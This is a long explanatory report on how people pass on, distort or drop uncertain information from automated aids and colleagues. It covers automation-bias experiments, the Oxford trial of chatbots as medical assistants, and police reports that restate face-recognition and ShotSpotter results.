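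Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already knew than on facts that only some members knew.

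The information about the Uruzgan convoy was divided in a similar way. Everyone involved knew that insurgents were talking about an attack, but the analyst's judgement about flanking stayed in a chat room and the lawyer's advice stayed in Kandahar. The experiments explain only part of this, because their participants sat together and could share anything they knew, while the analysts had no radio link to the controller.

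### Whether a second person catches the error

A second person should help a great deal if both watch independently. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a test of this with 144 students. Forty-eight worked alone on a simple flight simulation and the rest worked in 48 pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events on the screen. It failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students could have caught these errors by checking gauges and a map that they knew were always accurate.

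Adding a second person made no measurable difference. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. If the two people in a pair had each missed events at that rate independently, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the pairs were not quite two full-time observers. Real co-pilots also have other work, but the result may reflect divided attention as much as teamwork. Skitka also cites a study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task.

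Mosier and her colleagues then tested professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). They found that two-person crews were about as prone to automation bias as the solo pilots in their earlier work. Crews also had phantom memories like those in the 1998 study, so a second pilot does not guarantee an accurate account of what the instruments showed. According to Skitka, however, the experiment had no matching group of solo pilots, which makes it weaker evidence than the student study about the effect of a second person.

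Neither experiment measured relay errors. Participants erred by trusting a faulty machine, and nobody had to report a correct reading to someone else. But the pairs, like a colleague of someone relaying a reading, could check an accurate display and object, and they often did not.

Warning people about the problem had mixed results. Students who learned about these two kinds of error followed 2.59 false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Simply telling students they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference. Among the professional crews, neither training nor on-screen reminders helped.

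### One AI answer and many people

When several people consult the same AI system, their agreement may reflect very little human judgement. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled this mathematically for social media in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. In the model, a platform shows everyone the same AI prediction about whether a news story is true. Users judge the story one after another, and each has the prediction, the earlier users' judgements and their own private impression to go on.

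Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each person's own impression is right 70% of the time. If the first user's impression contradicts the AI, a rational user follows the AI because its evidence is stronger. The second user learns nothing from that judgement, because the first would have agreed with the AI whatever their own impression. The second user then follows the AI too, and so does everyone after them. Even if a hundred people agree in this way, their agreement adds no evidence to the AI's single prediction.

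If the figures are reversed, so that people are right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, the first user acts on their own impression. But if that user agrees with the AI, the combined odds that they are right are about 9 to 1, which outweighs the next user's impression. Everyone then follows, so the group's answer depends only on the AI and the first user.

Following the AI stops mistaken impressions from spreading when the AI is right, but it also hides the impressions that could have corrected the AI when it is wrong. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but those errors are harder for a crowd to overturn.

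Real people are less consistent than the model's rational users. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average person gave the AI's judgement less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgements of three to six other people. A minority relied on the AI so heavily that they would follow it immediately. In simulations, giving different users different AI signals made the crowd's judgements more informative.

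The experiment used news stories, so the exact weights may not apply in a hospital or control room, but decision-makers there still have to judge how much independent evidence they have. If two colleagues recommend the same course of action after reading the same chatbot's answer, the decision-maker needs to know whether either of them already held that view before reading it.

### When teams do correct errors

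Teams can be much more accurate than individuals. If three people each read a display correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. For this to work, at least two of them have to look for themselves and report what they see before hearing the others.

Discussion also helps when one member can demonstrate the answer. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a difficult logic puzzle, which was solved by 9% of students working alone and 75% of groups. Someone who understood the puzzle could explain it, and the others could then see that the answer was right. The replay operator in the Díaz case could similarly point to the picture. The Uruzgan analysts, by contrast, were describing small figures in poor video, and the sensor operator asked for a still image after their first report.

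Even one honest ally makes it easier to disagree. When Asch gave participants a partner who answered correctly, they accepted the majority's wrong answer only a quarter as often. When they could write their answers privately, their errors fell by about two-thirds.

People's responsibilities and mental state also seem to matter. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people relied less blindly on automation when they were responsible for overall performance or accuracy. *Always in (partner) action?* found that teamwork may improve simulated flying, but only when pilots are in a suitable state of mental control.

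First officers may find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse. In a 1994 review of 37 major airline accidents, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge an error in 31 of them. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of the 37 accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. Captains may also take the controls when conditions are difficult, which would explain some of the imbalance.

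Rank could have prevented a correction on the morning of the Uruzgan strike, but it did not. Colonel Gus Benton, a senior commander at Bagram, believed that the vehicles were getting closer to the troops, though he had not looked at a map. When his deputy defended the plan to wait, Benton swore at the idea and left the room. He then telephoned Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit in Kandahar, who understood that Benton wanted an attack.

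Petit's staff examined Benton's account rather than just repeating it. One of them measured the distance to the vehicles as 12.8 kilometres, and the lawyer explained why he thought a strike was unjustified. They agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The staff had the same video as Benton, but they also had the distance measurement and a lawyer whose job included objecting, and they thought they had enough time. They had less time than they thought, because the ground force commander did not know about their plan and was about to order the strike.

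People need to trust colleagues because nobody can check everything. But a colleague's general reliability is a poor guide to whether they have checked a particular display. This kind of trust misled the officer advising Captain Rogers on the Vincennes and, by one account, kept the captain of the Sides silent.

Too little trust can do similar damage. One of the Florida analysts complained to McHale that the Predator crew were "very quick to disregard our assessments". The crew had some reason for caution, since the analysts made mistakes. But the crew accepted reports of weapons much more readily than reports of children, although both came from the same people watching the same video.

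## What people pass on from an AI's medical answer

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache can pass on its answer selectively, as the Predator crew did with the analysts' messages. The answer usually lists several possible causes, and the person may repeat only one or two of them to a partner or a doctor. The person may also have left out symptoms when describing the headache to the chatbot.

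### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured both losses in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having certain symptoms, such as those of a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

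Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that the symptoms might indicate, and the researchers merged those lists into an answer key. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition in the key.

Most participants consulted one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), the type of AI behind modern chatbots. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. For comparison, the researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to each model.

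The percentages below show how often each model named at least one relevant condition. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions in participants' final answers.

| | Model given the whole case | Model talking to a user | Relevant conditions per final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
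| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the three models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole case and 69% of the time in conversation with users. Fewer than 34.5% of the users' final answers named one. Relay errors can contribute only to this second drop, because the first comes from conversations in which the model never named a relevant condition.

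The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user left necessary information out of the first message, and in nine of those the user never added further symptoms. One user given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, the model's answer focused on Saudi Arabia, which the user had mentioned but which was not central to the case.

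Two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain much of the difference, though Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency.

The second drop was larger, at about 34 percentage points against 26 for the first. Command R+ named a relevant condition most often in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest, so the drop did not depend only on how often the right condition appeared on the screen. The reason is not clear from the trial.

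### Choosing from a mixed list

Some of the second drop would have happened even if every user had read and remembered everything. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were correct. Users then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They shortened the list but did little to separate the correct suggestions from the wrong ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose users had picked their 1.33 conditions from the 2.21 at random. They would have kept any given condition about 60% of the time:

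1.33 / 2.21 = 0.60

If each successful conversation contained one correct condition, which is close to the average, the share of final answers with a correct condition would have been:

0.60 × 69% = 41%

Random shortening could therefore account for about 27 of the 34 points, even if no user misread or forgot anything. The estimate treats every user as average, although some listed several correct conditions and most listed none. It also ignores any conditions that users thought of themselves. Even so, it is a reason not to treat all 34 points as misreporting.

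The wording of the question suggests the same conclusion. The researchers asked for the conditions "you consider relevant to your decision", not for what the chatbot had said. A user who read "meningitis", thought it unlikely and left it out had answered honestly. The omission would become a relay error if the user gave the same list to a doctor who took it for the chatbot's full answer.

Some users seem to have left out the AI's answer unintentionally. In *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article for the vaccine alliance Gavi, a GP on the research team writes that participants "did not always notice or remember" the diagnosis when summarising. The article gives no figure for how often this happened. Failing to notice is close to what Manzey and his colleagues saw in the students who opened the right reading but came away with the wrong value.

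Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers' software allowed for misspellings and alternative wordings, and in a hand-checked sample of 200 answers it wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted two.

The University of Oxford's public announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, gave more weight to the chatbots' mistakes. It opened with their "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information", although it later described a communication breakdown in both directions. The criticism is fair, since two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong. But even when a chatbot had named a relevant condition, about half of its users did not include one in their final answer.

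### Why the control group did better

People without a chatbot named a relevant condition more often than chatbot users did, in 47% of cases according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. They also did better on "red flag" conditions, the serious ones a doctor would want to rule out.

Bean and colleagues did not test the reason. One possibility is that a health website usually covers one condition per page, with its name at the top, while a chatbot mentions several in the middle of a paragraph. The control group could also choose sources they already knew how to use.

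The chatbot users did about as well as the control group at choosing the right level of care, even though a long list of diagnoses was less of an obstacle on this question, which had one right answer out of five. Overall, 43% of answers were correct, compared with 20% for guessing and 56.3% for the models alone.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the human participants and consult the same three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of their final answers. This suggests that a person who described the case fully and kept track of the reply could have done much better than the typical participant. It doesn't show how to help real people do so, because the simulated scores were unrelated to how difficult real people found each scenario.

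### Newer systems and better interviews

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are very old by now. More medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already found a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had all the facts. Newer systems could still narrow the gap by getting more information from the patient, and the evidence for this is fairly good. They could also present the answer so that it is less likely to be lost when the patient passes it on, but there is very little evidence on this.

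In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app discussed their symptoms with an experimental chatbot built on the company's Gemini model. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user. Two of them worked through the questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions.

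The researchers counted an answer as correct if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health professional. On average, the interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The versions that used the doctors' questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

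These percentages aren't comparable with Oxford's 69%, because the illnesses, the scoring and the number of suggestions all differed. But the comparison within the study was randomised, and it is good evidence that a chatbot is more accurate when it asks questions before answering.

Breda and colleagues assessed the chatbot's list but did not measure what users took away from it. Their study also relied on participants to report their doctors' diagnoses, and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have misreported them.

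They attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or mistaken information from users, and Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interpret the trial similarly in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. But the trial's figures show that more than half of the fall in performance came after a relevant condition had already appeared in the conversation, so a better interview alone can't recover that part.

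Better interviews could still help a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first loss the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors have always closed it by taking a history. It cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

AI models do not yet take medical histories very well. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 cases, seven models had to reconstruct each case through conversation before making a diagnosis. The best was right or partly right in about 54% of cases and the worst in 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent model, scored 50.3%. The cases may well be harder than the everyday complaints in the Oxford study, so we can't tell from these scores whether models have improved since 2024.

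One design addresses the second loss, at least in principle. Sayres and colleagues built a chatbot that puts its clarifying questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, so the user doesn't have to search for the answer among the questions. In a randomised comparison, 130 people with their own health questions tried this chatbot and an ordinary version of Gemini, and rated the new one as more helpful and better suited to their situation. But the study measured opinions, and a layout that people like may not help them remember what it displayed.

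A clinic in Boston avoided this problem by sending doctors the transcripts of their patients' conversations with a chatbot. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment and received a list of possible diagnoses. If a patient forgot half the list, it would do less harm because the doctor could read the rest.

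The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that Google's parent company funded the study and that it had no comparison group. Without one, the study can't show how much the transcripts helped.

The GP writing for Gavi says that studies of newer chatbots for triage, the choice of how urgently to seek care, suggest that the same problems remain. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traced some of the apparent failures to how the tests were set up. If so, newer models may be better at triage than some tests suggest. But the study had no human participants, and tests of models alone can't show what happens when a person has to use the answer.

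A registry entry (Syfrah, 2025) describes a large Chinese trial in which 6,360 members of the public read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess, and then consulted either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine before answering again. Recording the first guess shows whether people abandoned an idea of their own or never had one. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry contains no results, so there is no good evidence yet that the second loss has shrunk for the general public.

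### Doctors who do worse than the AI alone

Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which doctors did worse than the AI, even though they know what the names mean. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. Brodeur and colleagues found that doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

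Radiologists in these studies give their own opinion of the X-ray, and nobody asks them to repeat the AI's. The results therefore don't show that people misreport what a machine tells them, though they are sometimes taken to. Suppose the AI puts the chance of pneumonia at 80%, and a radiologist who would have said 20% writes 40% after seeing the AI's figure. If the patient has pneumonia, the radiologist's answer is worse than the AI's, but it accurately reports the radiologist's own view, and the radiologist may still remember the 80%.

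Final answers alone can't distinguish this radiologist from one who misread the 80% as 30%. The experimenter would have to ask separately what the AI had displayed and what the doctor thought. Most trials ask only for the diagnosis. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), for example, recruited enough doctors to detect a 16% difference in diagnostic performance between those with and without the model's help. That is a sensible test of whether the model is useful, but it would not reveal a relay error.

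In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study outside medicine, participants answered factual questions using a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. This suggests that participants had probably read and doubted some of the correct answers they didn't adopt. The same may be true of the Oxford trial, where one user deliberately withheld a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions.

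People can also reliably write down a correct answer from an AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, 29 of the 34 students with the model identified the disease, while none of the 34 without it did.

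Those 29 almost certainly got the diagnosis from the model, so at most five students lost it or rejected it, even though its name is long and unfamiliar. Most of these students were about four years into medical school and could recognise a plausible diagnosis, which members of the public in the Oxford trial often could not.

### What people remember of an AI's answer

The most direct way to detect misreporting is to compare an AI's answer with a user's later account of it, but very few researchers have done this, in medicine or elsewhere. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 14 studies of chatbots meant to support communication between doctors and patients. Eleven of them evaluated the AI's text, and evidence from actual participants was limited.

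Some experiments have tested whether people remember what they were told about a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a label before the conversation saying they would be talking to an AI, while others saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them. At the end of the survey, 97.8% of the first group remembered the label, but only 79.1% of the second remembered the disclosure. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), 89.4% of the 1,060 people asked recalled that the researchers had introduced their chat partner as an AI.

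The high figures for the AI label probably overstate how well people remembered it. In the persuasion study, 98% of participants who saw no label also knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so someone who forgot the label could still have guessed its content. A persuasive purpose is harder to guess from the conversation, and the 79.1% may therefore be closer to the share of people who remember a single statement. That would mean about one person in five had forgotten it by the end of the survey, although remembering a notice is a different task from remembering a list of diagnoses.

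People may also forget where an idea came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they created with AI. Its 184 participants produced ideas and short texts, some with an AI's help and some without, and later had to say which were which. A patient who makes this mistake could repeat a chatbot's suggestion to a doctor as a personal suspicion, or present a personal suspicion as the chatbot's finding. The doctor would hear the right name for the illness in both cases, but would misjudge how much evidence supported it.

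*More than Decision Support* (2026) collected transcripts of patients' chatbot conversations and asked those who had also seen a doctor to describe the main differences between the doctor's advice and the chatbot's. Checking these descriptions against the transcripts would show how accurately patients report a chatbot's advice about their own health.

Bean and colleagues have published the Oxford data, which would allow a larger check. A researcher could count how often a relevant condition appeared in the conversation but not in that user's final answer. To learn why it was missing, someone would need to repeat the trial using the method from Manzey and his colleagues' life-support experiment. As soon as participants had given their answer, the experimenter would hide the conversation and ask which conditions the chatbot had named. Participants who could name the relevant condition had considered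 it and left it out, while those who could not had missed or forgotten it.

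## How police reports restate face-recognition and gunshot-detection results

A face search, like a chatbot's answer about a headache, usually produces a list of possibilities. Chatbot users in the Oxford trial often left the right condition out of their final answers. Police who pass on a face search result tend instead to report one name and leave out the uncertainty that came with the result.

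### What a face search returns

Police start with a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares it with the photos in a database and gives each photo a similarity score. It then displays the highest-scoring photos in order.

A face-recognition candidate list shows which faces in the database look most like the probe image, so it can be correct even if everyone on it is innocent. At most one of the people listed can be the culprit, and none of them is if the database doesn't contain the culprit's photo.

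A score of 93% is also easy to misread as a 93% chance that the two photos show the same person. Lawyers for a wrongly arrested man explain in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) that it does not mean this. The Florida database in that case held more than 38.5 million images. If only one innocent person's photo in a million would score 93% or more against a particular probe photo, a search would still turn up about 38 innocent lookalikes. Even if the culprit's photo also scored that high, each candidate would on average have only about a 1 in 40 chance of being the right person.

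The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for blurry stills. According to the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), face-recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. But no independent test has measured its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

### Robert Williams: from a lead to a "hit"

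In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later Detroit police sent stills from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, where Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner, ran a face-recognition search. Her sworn account is in the American Civil Liberties Union's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), from a lawsuit in which the group represented Robert Williams, the man police arrested.

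Two programs, Rank One and NEC, searched Michigan's driving-licence photos and mugshots, and each returned 243 pictures. They always return either 243 or none, so the length of the list does not depend on how many people resemble the suspect. Williams came ninth on Rank One's list and did not appear on NEC's. A search of the FBI's database returned nothing.

Coulson compared faces by eye and chose Williams. She testified that she "loved" the tip of his nose and the thickness of his cheeks. She knew that NEC had not returned him, and told a lawyer that she had done "nothing" with that information. She then emailed a lead report to a senior colleague, who agreed with it. The colleague did not receive the two lists, so they could judge whether the two faces looked alike but not whether someone else on the lists looked more like the thief.

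Coulson sent the same report to Detroit. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the ACLU filed for Williams, the report gave neither the score nor the other candidates, but it carried a prominent warning in capitals that it was "NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION" and was "AN INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY". In July 2019 Detective Donald Bussa requested an arrest warrant and wrote, "Facial recognition came back with a hit for suspect Robert Julian-Borchak Williams."

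The uncertainty disappeared in two stages. Coulson's screen showed the ranking and the score, but her report left them out, so Bussa could not have passed them on without asking for them. For him, this was a display fault that resulted from the state police's normal procedure. But he did have the warning, so calling the result a "hit" was a relay error. An officer might use "hit" loosely for any result, but a magistrate who read it beside the word "suspect" would probably have thought that the software had recognised the thief.

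Williams's lawyers accused Bussa of misleading the magistrate either deliberately, which would make this a lie, or recklessly. In a deposition published by the ACLU (2024), Bussa testified that he had received no training on face recognition when he became a detective. Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in 2024, so no jury decided what Bussa had understood.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. His lawyers say officers later admitted "the computer got it wrong". That puts too much blame on the computer, because a person had picked Williams. One program had ranked eight photos above his, and the other had not included him among its 243 photos.

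### Matches, identifications and silence

The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, of which 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Only 23 of those provided enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence, and 15 of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another claimed that the software had been used to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

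The review counts departments, so it doesn't show what share of arrests were based on a face search alone, or how many of those arrested were innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still open when the Post published its findings.

One of the wrongful arrests in the Post's investigation followed a correct match. A bank investigator looking into a fraudulent $36,000 cheque mistakenly sent Miami police a clip of Jason Vernau, a customer who had cashed a legitimate cheque the same day. The software identified Vernau, and police took the match to mean that he had committed the fraud.

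A Florida police officer made a weak face-recognition lead sound precise by quoting a percentage in a warrant request. After a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023, a sheriff's sergeant ran a search and emailed the result to the investigating officer. The officer wrote in his request that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". His department's rules described such results as "strictly investigative leads". Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the city. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, according to News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026).

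The complaint gives only Dillon's side and quotes neither the sergeant's email nor the system's output, so it is unclear who first called the score a "match". If the officer's notes are accurate, he repeated the sergeant's words faithfully, and the content had already changed before it reached him.

Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, wrongly assumed that images from a bank fraud had gone through the state's own face-recognition system, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Officers in neighbouring West Fargo had run them through Clearview AI, a commercial system. West Fargo police told CNN that it "identified a potential suspect with similar features", Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. A Fargo detective reportedly wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect on facial features, body type and hairstyle (PPC Land, *AI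 facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*). A reader could take this for the detective's independent judgement, although the software had selected Lipps because she resembled the suspect. She spent more than five months in custody, and Fargo's police chief apologised for mistakes in the case, Ratanpal (2026) reported.

Other reports leave out the software altogether. beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* summarises an earlier Washington Post investigation that drew on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer with the first identification, according to the extract in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. The first wording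 hides how the suspect was identified, and the second gives a false source, which is a lie if the officer knows it is false.

Omitting a face-recognition search from a warrant application matters even if the police have the right person. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* describes a Cleveland murder investigation in which Clearview returned several possible matches, including Qeyeon Tolbert. Police did not mention the Clearview search when they applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's home, where they found what they said was the murder weapon. A trial judge excluded the evidence, and the prosecution appealed.

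| Person | What the search produced | What police wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Ninth on one list of 243, absent from another; a report marked "NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION" | "came back with a hit" |
| Robert Dillon | A list of possible matches, according to his lawyers | "a 93% match on facial features" |
| Christopher Gatlin | Names and photos of several people | "has been identified" |
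| Angela Lipps | "a potential suspect with similar features" | Appeared to match on face, body type and hairstyle |
| Qeyeon Tolbert | Several possible matches | No mention of the search in the warrant application |

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames the police rather than the software. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* objects that the software itself often produces false matches. Each is right about part of the process. A search that always returns the closest faces will often return only innocent people, especially when the image is poor, but this does much less harm if everyone who handles the results knows it.

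### Why a line-up seems to confirm the search

Police often follow a face search with a photo line-up. Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face searches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. Because the count includes only wrongful arrests, it doesn't show how often such line-ups mislead.

A line-up places the suspect's photo among "fillers", photos of people known to be innocent who look roughly like the suspect. This can be a fair test if police suspect someone because of evidence such as a fingerprint. After a face search, however, the suspect is in the line-up because he resembles the culprit, while the fillers are there because they resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect will therefore usually look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, and the psychologist Gary Wells told the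 Washington Post that witnesses are "of course" going to pick him.

Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit from six photos 80% of the time. A pick favours guilt by almost 5 to 1 if the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect one time in six, but by only 4 to 3 if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. A face-recognition search can turn up such a lookalike, so treating the search and the line-up as two separate identifications is a form of false corroboration.

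How much a line-up adds depends on what the witness saw. In Detroit, Bussa used a security consultant as the witness, though she had not been in the shop and had only watched the video police already had. According to Williams's lawyers, a detective had told her about the face-recognition match, and she held a still from the video beside the photos while she chose. Her choice therefore added almost nothing to the face-recognition search. Bussa told the magistrate that she had identified Williams but not that she had never seen the thief in person.

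The restaurant manager in Jacksonville Beach was a better witness because she had seen the man several times and called him a regular customer. She could have ruled Dillon out, especially since he says he has a scar from his hairline to his nose. Instead, she picked him and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The officer told the court that she had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which made it sound as if two sources had agreed. He did not mention that she had called the man a regular or that Dillon lived hundreds of miles away.

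Gatlin's line-up in St Louis was worse. The victim, a security guard with a brain injury, told police he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin, who then spent 16 months in jail. A judge excluded the identification after watching an officer's body-camera video of the session, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

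### The firecracker that became a gunshot

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. Its software classifies each sound, and then an employee listens to the recording and can change the label. The employee does more than relay the software's label, because the recording is a second source of evidence.

Prosecutors charged Michael Williams with fatally shooting Safarian Herring inside Williams's car in Chicago on 31 May 2020. Pretrial evidence showed that ShotSpotter's software had first classed a noise as a firecracker, with 98% confidence, and that a reviewer had quickly relabelled it a gunshot, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence.

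The company, now called SoundThinking, considers the label change innocuous. Its *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022) quotes a published account in which the reviewer checked the audio and changed the label within a minute of the detection. After Chicago settled with Williams in March 2026, SoundThinking (2026) added that police had arrested him almost three months after the alert and that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter. It also said it had contacted prosecutors, unprompted, to explain that the system is not designed to detect gunfire inside a closed vehicle.

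The Associated Press reported that police and prosecutors used ShotSpotter data as evidence when they charged Williams. The company's warning suggests that prosecutors were relying on the data to show something it could not.

Another accusation against SoundThinking has weakened. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that one of its engineers had later changed the sound's address to the street where Williams was driving, about a mile away. The AP later clarified that both of the company's reports had also included maps and coordinates. SoundThinking maintains that the coordinates never changed and that the engineer only corrected the street address to match the location the sensors had found.

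The reviewer may have been right about the sound. The software's 98% is only its own estimate and means little unless someone has checked how often sounds with that score turn out to be firecrackers. But an officer who receives a gunshot alert needs to know whether the software and the reviewer disagreed. If the alert carries only the final label, the officer can't tell that the reviewer overrode the software.

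The Associated Press article *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* cites a 2021 company account that reviewers reversed the gunshot-detection software's decision 10% of the time. The company did not answer when the AP asked whether that was still true. The figure does not measure how often the reviewers were right. If the software had mislabelled 10% of sounds, reviewers who changed 10% of the labels could have corrected every error or doubled the number of errors. To measure the reviewers' accuracy, the company would have to test them on recordings whose source was already known.

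The reviewers' instructions leave a lot to judgement. The Associated Press found that reviewers are told to consider whether the sound pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics, told the AP that some recordings are just a series of pings and that "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

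Police can also influence the label, so when they cite it as evidence of a shot, they may be citing their own belief. Manufacturing Business Technology's *How AI-Powered Tech Landed Man in Jail with Scant Evidence* reports that a ShotSpotter engineer, testifying in 2016 about a shooting in Rochester, New York, said an employee had reclassified a helicopter sound as a bullet because the police told them to.

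### New rules and their effects

Printing a warning on the output is not enough. The ACLU of Maryland wrote to that state's police that in most known wrongful arrests after face searches, police had received a warning that the result was only a lead. Cases in which an officer read the warning and dropped the lead seldom become public, so the warnings may work more often than these arrests suggest.

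Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams goes further than earlier rules. It bars police from arresting anyone based solely on a face search (Acker and O'Hara, 2023, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). It also bars line-ups based solely on a face search and requires examiners to tell detectives, courts and lawyers what made a search less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. If the last rule had applied in 2019, Bussa might have learned that Williams came ninth on one list and was missing from the other.

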